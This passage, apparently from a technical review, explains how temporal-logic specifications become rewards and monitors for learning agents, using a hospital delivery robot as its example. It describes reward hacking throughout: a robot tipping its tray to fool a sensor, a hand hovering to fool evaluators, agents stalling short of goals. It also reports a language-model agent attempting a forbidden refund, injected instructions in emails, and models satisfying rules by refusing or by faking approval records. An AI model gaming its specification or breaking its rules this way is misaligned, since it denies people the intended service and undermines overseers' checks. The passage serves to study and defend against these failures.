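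The fault arises because the reward cannot depend on whether the agent has already visited a bad state. If the state also records this, the designer can penalise only the first visit, or reward the goal only if the agent has avoided bad states. The product with an automaton adds this record to the state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proved more generally that no Markov reward captures certain sets of acceptable policies. Suppose the robot visits two wards in turn, each with a left and a right door, and has to use the same side in both. A Markov reward gives each door in each ward a value, and a policy's value is the sum for the two doors it uses. "Left, left" and "right, right" together use the same four doors as "left, right" and "right, left", so the two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones. The reward therefore can't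 rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Remembering the last door would again solve the problem.

Memory isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* includes tasks that concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. An example would be requiring that a robot always be able to get back to its dock, even if it never goes there. LTL can't express this requirement either, because its formulas describe one trace at a time.

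### Choosing a method

A designer can now choose among several methods. Applied to the patrol, with the same round lengths as before, they give these results:

| Method | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, discount factor 0.999 | 49.5 | 66.2 | Risky |
| Average reward per step | 0.05 | 0.067 | Risky |
| Eventual discounting | 1 | 0.8 | Safe |
| Omega-regular reward machine | Satisfaction 1, then reward 49.5 | Satisfaction 0.8 | Safe |

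**Reward machines** are the most flexible of these, because the designer sets the reward for each transition. The automaton for the response rule becomes a reward machine once its accepting transitions give a reward of 1. The designer could instead give 5 for a delivery and subtract 1 for each step of waiting. But nothing ensures that the total reward agrees with any formula, and a machine with finitely many states can't count without limit. It can't check, for example, that the robot eventually brings back as many empty trays as it has handed out doses. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends reward machines with variables that can store such counts. It also gives the agent access to the machine's current state. Without that access, the agent could take the same action in the same place and receive different rewards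 for no visible reason.

**Omega-regular reward machines** combine such rewards with a temporal goal. Among the policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the goal, the agent chooses one that maximises discounted reward. In the office, it avoids the wire and then completes its safe rounds as quickly as it can. Hahn and colleagues implement this by adding f times the probability of satisfaction to the reward, where f is a large number. In the patrol at 0.999, the repair adds about 16.8 to the reward but lowers the probability of satisfaction by 0.2, so f has to exceed about 84. Hahn and colleagues prove that some f is always large enough, but how large it must be depends on the environment, much like the penalty for a disabled robot. In their version of the office, which had 876 states in the product, the learned policy avoided the wire after 350,000 training episodes.

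The ranking also lets the robot postpone docking. Suppose it earns 1 for every step on the ward and 0 for every step in the dock, and its temporal goal is G F k, to dock again and again. It can always increase its reward by delaying the first docking, so no policy is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 1,000 make up only about 0.004% of the possible total. A robot that stays on the ward until then and docks repeatedly afterwards still satisfies the goal, and loses at most that small share of the reward.

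Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, call such strategies "seldom practically satisfactory". In their example, a robot has to keep visiting a clean and a dirty laboratory, and pays a decontamination fee in between. If the fees and the temporal goal were its only incentives, it would keep putting off its visits. They prevent this by also paying the robot more than the fee for each trip from the clean laboratory to the dirty one.

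**Average reward** suits robots that work without a break. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) translate temporal goals into rewards whose long-run average the agent maximises during one uninterrupted run. They point out that most earlier methods repeatedly reset the environment to its starting state, which is impossible in a working hospital, and that discounting favours the near future. A discount factor very close to 1 reduces this bias but makes learning slow and unstable.

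Their guarantee assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes the patrol, because a disabled robot stays disabled. If a technician always came to repair it, the assumption would hold, and both policies would satisfy the goal with probability 1. The assumption removes the conflict between speed and satisfaction, and a designer has to check whether it holds in the building. Even if it does, the automaton can break it. The automaton for F d moves to a final state after the first handover and never returns, so the product contains states that the agent can't reach again. Kazemi and colleagues construct their reward machines to avoid this problem.

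The method also covers only absolute liveness properties, which a satisfying trace still satisfies after any finite beginning is added to it. F d, G F k and F G k qualify. The response rule, G(r → F d), doesn't, because a quiet night satisfies it but a quiet night preceded by an unanswered request violates it. Kazemi and colleagues suggest putting an F in front of any formula that doesn't qualify. For the response rule, this gives F G(r → F d), which requires the robot to answer every request from some step on but lets it ignore any finite number before that. If a night has twenty requests and none come afterwards, the robot could ignore all twenty and still satisfy the new formula.

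## Rewarding partial satisfaction

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. A reward built from an automaton stays at zero until the first accepting transition, and for F d, "eventually a handover", that transition is the handover itself. Suppose a robot moving at random completes a handover in one run out of 10,000. It then has about a 61% chance of getting through its first 5,000 runs without any reward. Until the first handover, this kind of reward, which researchers call sparse, is the same for a run that ends at the patient's door as for one spent in the dock.

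Graded semantics replace true and false with a number that rises as a run comes closer to satisfying the formula. This gives the learner feedback on its progress before its first success. But runs with the same truth value can receive different numbers, and the agent optimises for the higher number.

### Signal temporal logic

The usual graded language is signal temporal logic (STL). It has the time intervals of metric temporal logic, but its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities such as distance and speed. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines each basic statement by a function h of the system's state, and the statement is true when h is at least 0. For "the robot is within 1 metre of the patient", h is 1 minus the distance in metres. The robustness of a basic statement is the value of h, and the robustness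 of longer formulas follows from their parts:

| Formula | Robustness at a given time |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ in the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ in the interval |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | For each time in the interval, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the result is the largest of these |

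A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative, while a robustness of zero is compatible with either. The size of the number is a safety margin. If the robot gets no closer to the patient than 0.2 metres, "eventually within 1 metre" has a robustness of 0.8, so the verdict would hold despite a sensor error of almost 0.8 metres.

### What maximum and minimum hide

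Suppose a robot makes two runs of 100 steps. It comes within 0.1 metres of the patient for a single step in the first run, and stays 0.2 metres away for fifty steps in a row in the second. At all other times it is 2 metres away, where the score of 1 minus distance is −1. The robot must also keep clear of the equipment around the bed, and in both runs it does so with 0.05 metres to spare.

| Goal or rule | Brief touch | Fifty-step stay |
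|---|---|---|
| Eventually near | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Eventually near, and always clear | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Near for fifty steps in a row, F G[0,49] near | −1 | 0.8 |
| Average nearness over the run | −0.98 | −0.1 |

"Eventually" scores the brief touch higher than the stay because the maximum depends only on the best step, but a nurse trying to take a dose from the gripper would prefer the stay. When "always clear" is added, this difference no longer shows in the score, because the minimum depends only on the worst part. Once the robot is within 0.95 metres of the patient, moving closer doesn't raise its score unless it also gives the equipment more room.

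Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the minimum directs the learner to whichever part of the task is limiting its score. But which part that is depends on the units. If the designer measures clearance in centimetres, it becomes 5 instead of 0.05, the combined scores return to 0.9 and 0.8, and the agent prefers the brief touch again, even though every run that satisfied the formula still does. Li and colleagues had to put their quantities on a common scale by hand.

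Conditional rules have a worse problem. For the rule "whenever a person is within 1 metre, move slower than 0.5 metres per second", robustness at each step is the larger of two numbers: the distance to the nearest person minus 1, and 0.5 minus the speed. A robot standing still at a bedside scores 0.5. One that stays 4 metres from everybody scores 3, whatever its speed. When the rule is scored only as true or false, this vacuous satisfaction ties with the intended behaviour, but under robustness it scores six times as high.

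The best remedy for the brief touch is to put the duration into the formula, as in the third row of the table. Another is to replace the maximum or minimum with an average. This favours the long stay, but both runs have negative averages even though they satisfy "eventually near", so the sign no longer shows whether a run satisfies the formula. For "always clear", a run that violates the formula can have a positive average. A robot with 0.5 metres to spare for 99 steps and a collision scored at −0.2 on the last step has an average of 0.49. A designer can correct the sign for "always" by averaging only the negative values whenever there are any, which gives this run −0.2.

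In one experiment in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used addition for "or" and "eventually" and multiplication for "and" and "always", with scores meant to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplication restores the difference between the two runs, which score 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. But it also lowers the scores of longer runs. A robot that scores 0.95 at each of 100 steps gets 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for "always".

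### Truncated LTL rewards

In 2017, Li and colleagues proposed truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) as a remedy for reward hacking. It uses the same maxima and minima as STL but doesn't require a time interval on every operator. Their example is a robot putting a beer in the fridge. The task has no natural deadline, and a badly chosen deadline could rule out every motion the robot's hardware can manage.

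They first tested it on a simulated arm with three joints. In one task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order. They compared the TLTL reward with a discrete reward, which gave points for reaching goals and deducted points near obstacles, and with a continuous reward based on distances. Each comparison used four random seeds. A well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as TLTL on the single goal, but TLTL did considerably better on the sequence, where the discrete reward was too sparse for the arm to learn anything useful.

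They then trained a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put bread in a toaster. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, and each attempt lasted about six seconds. In ten trials afterwards, the robot trained on TLTL succeeded every time. The one trained on a handmade reward never learned when to open its gripper.

These experiments didn't test for reward hacking. The simulations graded every policy by the formula itself, and the paper reports a success rate for the toaster trials without defining success separately from the formula. The reward for the single-goal task had a loophole that such grading can't detect. The formula for "reach the goal and stay there" begins with F G, and over a finite run its robustness equals the score at the last step, so an arm that arrives at the last moment gets the same reward as one that arrives early and stays. Li and colleagues did notice that the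 Baxter quivered slightly because the formula didn't limit joint effort, and they suggested adding a limit.

### Paying at every step

A TLTL reward is graded, but it arrives only at the end of a run, so the learner must still work out which of several hundred actions helped. Many researchers therefore reward the learner with the current robustness at every step, but the learner can then earn less total reward by finishing the task than by leaving it unfinished.

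Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 minus its distance to the patient in metres at every step, and the run ends when it hands over the dose. Hovering 0.2 metres away gives 0.8 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 0.8/0.01 = 80 over an endless run, whereas the handover gives 1 and ends all further reward. The designer would have to add a bonus of about 80 to make delivery the better choice. If the run instead continued after the handover and gave 1 per step from then on, delivering would be worth 100, which is more than hovering.

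Negative scores create the opposite incentive. A robot 2 metres from the patient loses 1 at every step, so if a collision ends the run, the robot may lose less by colliding early than by approaching slowly and carefully.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) describes a real agent that stopped halfway. A cart balancing a pole had to go to region A on its left and then to region B on its right. It earned 1 point per step for keeping the pole up, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. In some of the ten training runs, the cart kept earning 2 points per step and never went on to B. Its total was around 800, compared with about 3,000 for carts that completed the task. Unlike the hovering robot, these carts were not maximising their reward. They could safely keep earning 2 points per step, whereas going to B to earn more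 risked dropping the pole.

The team fixed this with an STL formula, F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0), where x is the cart's position. The formula becomes true, and the episode ends, once the cart has stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between step 100 and step 200. All ten training runs with this rule reached about 3,000. However, the rule is easy to escape, because every stretch it covers includes steps 200 to 400. A cart that crosses to the right for one step in that period can spend the rest of the episode on the left.

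Balakrishnan and Deshmukh also used a cart and pole, and computed the reward over a short moving window of 15 steps. Under the usual reward, which is given for every step that the pole stays up, agents learned to let the cart drift slowly sideways, because the episode ended before the cart left the track. The paper calls this reward hacking. Their formula required a nearly upright pole, a cart close to the centre and, eventually, a speed near zero. The agent trained with this formula learned to balance the pole sooner, but the published curves show only episode length and reward, not whether the drift stopped.

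### Monitors for quantitative LTLf

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds per-step rewards from LTLf formulas. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, "not" subtracts the value from 1, and the other operators use minimum and maximum as before. A monitor stores the running minima and maxima in registers and, after every step, gives a reward equal to the formula's value on the trace so far, multiplied by a weight. Unlike a robustness of 0.8, a value of 0.8 doesn't imply that the formula is true. If any safety formula fails, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run. This reward has to be lower than what the agent would otherwise receive. If the agent is losing a point per step as a time penalty, for example, a fixed reward of zero would leave it better off after a failure.

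Giving reward at every step can also change which behaviour a formula rewards. In LTLf, G F k depends only on whether k holds at the last step, and the monitor evaluates the formula at each step as if that step were the last. The robot therefore receives reward for every step it spends in the dock, and it gets the most reward by never leaving.

The monitor's memory causes another problem. For "eventually near", two robots in the same place can receive different rewards because one came closer to the patient earlier. In the paper's formal model, the agent observes the monitor's state but not the registers that store this earlier distance, so it may be unable to tell why its reward differs.

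Adalat and Belardinelli tested their monitors in 12 simulated environments, with ten runs each in the six that need continuous control and 500 each in the six small grid worlds. They compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and handwritten rewards by a task-completion score that the agents never saw. These are some of the averages over training:

| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
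|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, and the difference was large in Acrobot. The handwritten reward was best in nine, although some handwritten rewards used information the monitors didn't have. In small grid worlds, grading often helped little. Distance to the goal ignores walls, so rewarding closeness can lead an agent into a dead end next to its target. Adalat and Belardinelli kept true-or-false propositions in several of these environments.

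The Mountain Car results are weaker than they look in the table. In this task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and reach a flag. The completion score is the car's position, rescaled so that the far left is 0 and the flag is 1. A car that never moves from the valley floor scores about 0.41, and none of the three rewards produced an average score much higher than that.

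The graded reward for this task also encourages not finishing. It gives up to 50 points per step for the best position so far and up to 25 for the best speed. A parked car gets about 20 points per step. Reaching the flag gives at most 75 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to climb almost to the flag and stay there until time runs out. The averages can't show whether any car learned to do this.

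### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, decided against maximising expected robustness because a few excellent runs can outweigh frequent violations. Suppose a careful robot satisfies its formula in every run with a margin of 0.1, while a bold one has a margin of 1.5 in 40% of runs and −0.5 in the rest. The bold robot's average margin is 0.3, three times the careful robot's, even though it violates the formula in 60% of runs.

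The method turns an STL formula into a reward machine with clocks. Whenever the formula sets a new deadline, the machine creates a copy of itself with its own clock. It spreads a total weight of 1 over the copies and gives reward in proportion to the weight in accepting states. It accounts for margins by adding imaginary sensor noise. In the worked example, a robot exactly on the edge of a region counts as half inside, one that is 0.1 inside counts as 60% inside, and one that is 0.5 or more inside counts as fully inside. The machine therefore rewards a safety margin only up to 0.5.

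A policy with the maximum return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. The agent must receive the full reward at every step to reach that maximum, so for F d the guarantee applies only if the handover happens immediately.

A return just below 1 can be misleading because of how the machine divides its weight. For example, G(r → F[0,12] d) requires a handover within twelve steps of every request. If each request lasts one step, each one moves half of the remaining weight to a copy that times the response, and the other half stays to monitor later requests. If the robot delivers in time, the copy's weight permanently counts as accepting. After ten answered requests, only 1/1,024 of the weight can still be lost. The robot can then ignore every later request and lose about 0.1% of its reward per step, although its probability of satisfying the formula is 0.

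In the experiments, agents controlled a cart or one of four robot arms and hands. They had to move a measured position above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required a return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents received the current robustness at every step and kept information about the past through stored observations or a recurrent neural network. Each method had five random seeds and 400,000 training steps per environment.

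On the easier task, the agents with reward machines soon satisfied the formula in every test run, and the other agents were competitive only with one robot arm. On the harder task, the other agents did much worse, while those with reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. Agents whose reward machine lacked the imaginary noise satisfied the formula almost as often but with smaller margins, so partial credit for margins made little difference to whether agents succeeded in these tasks.

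The advantage over the other agents could come from the difference in memory, the difference in reward, or both. The comparison agents may also have had an incentive to fail early, because robustness is negative until the agent has made both visits, and leaving the permitted range ended the episode.

### Potential-based shaping

If the extra rewards for intermediate progress are potential-based, they can guide a learner early without changing which policy is best. In this method, which Adalat and Belardinelli trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, the designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as 1 minus the distance to the patient. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

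γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Approaching the patient earns a bonus and retreating costs about as much. Hovering at 0.2 metres with γ = 0.99 now earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 per step, where paying the score directly gave 0.8.

Over a run of T steps, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same if the other term is the same for all of them. In an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, that term shrinks to zero. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every final state, including those where time runs out.

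Forgetting this can reverse a preference. Take runs of fixed length with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a handover. A timid robot hovers at 0.2 metres until time runs out and never delivers. Another tries a difficult route, which ends in a handover at the patient's side with probability 0.2 and 2 metres away otherwise. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both, the scores are:

| Policy | Original reward | With a final potential of 1 minus distance | With a final potential of 0 |
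|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Try the route | 0.2 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 | 0.2 |

The shaping must also use the learner's discount factor, and the potential must depend only on the learner's state. That state can include the state of an automaton, so the designer can give a higher potential to "dose collected" than to "no dose yet". The potential can depend on the closest approach so far only if the learner's state records that distance.

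The guarantee covers the optimal policy, not what an agent learns in a limited time. A misleading potential, such as a distance that ignores walls, can still slow learning or leave the agent in a dead end. Shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward, as Balakrishnan and Deshmukh point out. If the reward is for F d, a policy of pressing a dose on the first person the robot meets ranks as high after shaping as before, and the robot may learn it sooner.

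## Judging the finished agent against the formula and the intent

After training, the designer needs to know whether the agent satisfies the formula and whether satisfying the formula achieves what the designer wanted. Software can often check the first but not the second, because its only description of the purpose is the formula.

### Computing the probability of satisfaction

A finished agent follows a fixed policy, so no choices remain and the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that a run of this chain satisfies the formula.

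Suppose the robot waits in its dock until someone requests a dose, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. It then sets out. With probability 0.99 it delivers the dose and returns to the dock, and otherwise it jams on the way and never moves again. Let x be the probability of F d from the dock, y the probability after a request, and z the probability after a jam:

x = 0.9x + 0.1y
y = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01z
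z = z

The last equation has many solutions, and the smallest one is correct, as with the robot that always waits. So z = 0, and x = y = 0.99.

For the response rule, G(r → F d), the program combines the chain with the formula's automaton, then finds the smallest groups of states that a run can enter but never leave. In a finite chain, every run ends up in one of these groups with probability 1 and then visits all its states infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore the probability of ending up in a group with an accepting transition. Here the only such group is the jammed robot with a request outstanding, because the robot is bound to jam eventually if requests keep coming for ever. That group has no accepting transition, so the probability is 0, although the same policy satisfies F d with probability 0.99.

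Simulation would not show this. A tester who simulates shifts of 20 requests would see every request answered in about 82% of shifts (0.99²⁰). That figure is right for one shift but not for an endless run.

Exact calculation needs a finite model with known probabilities, which the designer of a learned robot may not have. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) note that for systems with continuous states, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy reaches a target with a required probability, so they estimate success rates from 1,000 simulated runs. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day, a 0.3% rate would still mean a failure every three or four days.

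### What a monitor can report

A monitor checks the real robot while it works. It has only the trace so far, so Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart gave it three possible verdicts:

- **True:** every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula.
- **False:** no infinite continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves that a monitor can reach these verdicts by a method called formula progression. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into a requirement on the rest of the trace. For F d, a step with a handover turns the formula into "true", and a step without one leaves it unchanged, so the monitor can never report a violation, however long the robot delays. For G ¬d, "never a handover", a step with a handover turns the formula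 into "false", and any other step leaves it unchanged.

| Formula | When a monitor can report "true" | When it can report "false" |
|---|---|---|
| F d | At the first handover | Never |
| G ¬d | Never | At the first handover |
| F[0,12] d | At a handover by step 12 | At step 12, if there has been no handover |
| k U r | At the first request, if the robot was docked until then | When the robot is out of its dock before any request |
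| G(r → F d) | Never | Never |

As the last row shows, no finite run can confirm or refute the response rule. Bauer and his colleagues call the beginning of a trace "ugly" if no finite continuation can lead to a definite verdict, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. Every beginning is ugly for the response rule, G(r → F d). F d and G ¬d are both monitorable, although a finite run can only confirm F d and can only refute G ¬d. A designer told that a formula is monitorable should therefore ask which verdicts the monitor can reach.

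Some monitors divide the inconclusive verdict further. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), Bauer and his colleagues later split it into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitors that Donnelly and colleagues use to reward agents have a similar pair, "currently true" and "currently false". Under such a scheme, G(r → F d) is currently false while a request is open and currently true otherwise. The hospital could usefully sound an alarm whenever the verdict stays "currently false" for half an hour, but this would add a deadline that the formula doesn't contain.

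### When the label is true and the condition is not

Model checkers and monitors both take the labels as given. Suppose the engineers define d as "the tray sensor reads empty". If the robot tips its tray over, the sensor reads empty and F d is true, even though the patient has no medicine. The monitor correctly reports "true", and the model checker correctly finds that a policy of always tipping the tray satisfies F d with probability 1.

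Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which the detector was a person. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The label was in effect "the evaluator sees a grasp", and the agent made it true without grasping anything.

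Several checks on the labelling function can reveal such behaviour:

- **Add an independent measurement.** A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. A nurse's record of doses received would expose the tipped tray.
- **Stage the errors by hand.** An engineer can tip the tray and see whether d becomes true, then hand over a dose with the sensor covered and see whether d stays false.
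- **Test the labels on the trained agent's own runs.** A sensor that is accurate on ordinary behaviour may be wrong on optimised behaviour.

The last check matters because an optimiser may learn to produce the rare cases in which a sensor is wrong. Suppose the tray sensor is wrong twice in 1,000 ordinary deliveries, an error rate of 0.2%, and both errors happen because the tray tipped over by accident. If a careful handover works 95% of the time but tipping the tray always makes the sensor read empty, the optimiser will tip the tray in every run, and the label will be wrong every time.

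The robot should also be unable to alter the independent record. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent's actions can't affect its task specification. In the real world, that specification is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, and an agent may be able to influence either.

### Reviewing runs that satisfy the formula

Checks on the labels find only the errors that someone thought to test. The designer can look for others by reviewing runs that satisfy the formula:

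1. Collect satisfying runs from the trained agent and from a planner told to satisfy the formula with as little effort as possible.
2. Pick out the cheapest runs and the strangest ones, such as those that are unusually short, visit unexpected places or make two sensors disagree.
3. Show the designer a video or a full record of each run, and have the designer mark the unacceptable ones.
4. Revise the formula or the labelling function, retrain the agent and start again.

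A random sample of satisfying runs isn't enough. If one satisfying run in 10,000 involves tipping the tray, a random sample of 100 will miss it 99% of the time. But an agent that saves effort by tipping the tray will do so in every run. The designer also has to see more than the labels, because they may be the same for a delivered dose and a dropped one.

The labels do, however, show where the repair belongs. If an unacceptable run has the same labels as an acceptable one, the labelling function has to change. If the labels differ, the designer can change the formula. A review might go like this, with separate propositions for each patient from the second revision on:

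| Goal | Cheapest satisfying run | Why the designer rejects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| F d, where d means that the tray is empty | The robot tips its tray over in the dock | Nobody gets the dose | Labelling function: d also requires a scan of a patient's wristband |
| F d with the new label | The robot scans the nearest patient and leaves a dose there | That patient hadn't asked for one | Formula: every request by a patient leads to a handover to that patient |
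| The new formula for each patient | The robot scans the right patient, who is asleep, and leaves the dose on the blanket | The patient may never find it | Labelling function: a nurse or the patient confirms receipt |

The designer should keep the marked runs and test each new version of the formula on them, since a repair can also exclude good behaviour. This review needs only one formula, so it can find faults that a comparison of candidate formulas by distinguishing traces would miss because all the candidates share them. But the review has no definite end, because the agent may still find a bad run after the reviewers have stopped finding them.

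### Automated refinement

Ambadkar and colleagues automated part of the revision step in a program called AutoSpec. It takes tasks built from instructions to reach one region while staying inside another, and breaks each task into legs. If the agent's success rate on a leg is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec analyses sampled runs and tries up to four changes. It can shrink the target region or enlarge the forbidden one, add a waypoint, restrict the leg's starting states, or add a detour through another part of the task.

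They tested each change in a simulated building designed to cause a particular failure:

| Cause of failure | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a room with no way out | Shrink the goal region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Enlarge the forbidden region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
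| Some starting points don't lead to the goal | Restrict the starting region | 40% | 80% |

A detour also let the agent succeed where a blocked route had left its success rate at 0%. On a harder task with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from near 0 to about 60% when combined with a learning algorithm called DiRL. It couldn't help a second algorithm, LSTS, which explored too thinly to produce any successful runs on the later legs for AutoSpec to study. Restricting the starting region may improve the robot's success rate in use by less than the table suggests if the robot can still find itself in the excluded states.

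These are improvements in learnability, not in how well the specification matches the designer's intent. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original one. AutoSpec therefore never swaps the task for an easier one, but it also can't restore acceptable runs that the original wrongly excluded. It can remove unacceptable runs, but only by accident, because it has no information about the designer's intent beyond the specification.

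AutoSpec also leaves the specification unchanged when a gaming agent succeeds often enough. If a robot satisfies F d by tipping its tray every time, its success rate is above any threshold. If the robot succeeded only sometimes, refinement could make things worse, because AutoSpec shrinks a target region to the part around the states that successful runs have reached. If those runs all ended with a tipped tray in the corridor, the refined target could be the corridor and exclude the patient's bedside.

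### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Researchers now apply temporal rules to language models that use software tools to do things such as look up orders or issue refunds. The trace is the sequence of tool calls. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such rules on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. They measured how often two leading models of 2025 broke the rules, both with ordinary customers and with hostile ones who asked for something forbidden, and then enforced the rules with their system, Agent-C.

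| Model and setting | Runs that broke a rule, ordinary customers | Runs that broke a rule, hostile customers | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules under Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 7% | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30% | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 8% | 29% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 29% | 22% | 43% |

Each setting had only 17 hostile tasks, so the figures in the third column are rough. In one of these tasks, a customer demanded a refund to a different account from the one used to pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions prohibited this.

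Under Agent-C, no run broke a rule. Before each tool call, Agent-C checks whether the agent could still finish within the rules after making it, and rejects the call if not. If the agent keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C substitutes an error message that has no other effect. An agent can therefore follow every rule without achieving anything, which is why the last column matters. In the airline setting, every run followed the rules but fewer than half completed the task. Without Agent-C, the models did slightly worse, completing 42% and 38% of these tasks within the rules.

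The labels are a weak point here too. Some rules require the customer's approval, which the agent records by calling a tool. If it can call this tool without asking the customer, it can satisfy the rule with a false record.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) measured rule-following and correct answers separately. They gave seven models arithmetic tasks with a prescribed order of tool calls and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Average scores ranged from 0.596 to 0.909, and a high score didn't guarantee good answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 and answered 94% of tasks correctly, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 and answered 43% correctly. Blocking a forbidden call with a warning, but allowing it if the model tried again, raised the rule score of five models and slightly lowered that of the other two. Rules containing "eventually" had to wait until the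 end of the run to be checked.

In another of their experiments, every name, file path and number in an answer had to appear in the output of some tool. Stricter instructions made the models satisfy this rule more often, but mostly by refusing to answer. A refusal contains nothing to check, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. The replacement test would have shown this.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to existing recordings of agents, some of them under attack by instructions hidden in emails or web pages. The rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money. In recordings of GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. These recordings didn't include approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, which a list of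 keywords could also have done. In the banking tasks, where honest customers also send money, the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

Kekatos and colleagues also found errors in their labelling function. It used the letters "ack" to identify approvals, but these also appeared in unrelated tool names in tasks involving the messaging program Slack. It also labelled some read-only calls as approvals or payments. Before they corrected these errors, the detection rate was 61.6%.

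Labelling is harder still when a rule concerns what an agent writes, such as "greet the customer warmly before anything else". In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels each event and a temporal-logic monitor judges the sequence. Even small models used this way matched or beat leading models that judged whole conversations by themselves. The leading models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. The monitor avoids that weakness, but its verdict can still be wrong if the labels are wrong.

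Some violations are beyond these rules even when the labels are correct:

| Violation | Why the rules miss it |
|---|---|
| A permitted message contains harmful text | The rules of Kekatos and colleagues cover the act of sending, not the meaning of the text |
| The agent requests a required refund, but the refund fails | Agent-C's rules can require a later call but not a particular result from it |
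| Two tool calls running in parallel interfere with each other | Elkoussy and Perez's formulas judge one trace at a time, and non-interference requires comparing several |
| The agent acts too late, uses too many resources or reveals private data | Elkoussy and Perez's current set of rules doesn't cover timing, resources or privacy |

Rates can also be difficult to formalise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary past-time LTL cannot directly express a limit on the share of false alarms over a rolling window, because the logic has no arithmetic. The survey recommends a metric first-order logic that can aggregate numbers, or a language designed for computing with streams of data.
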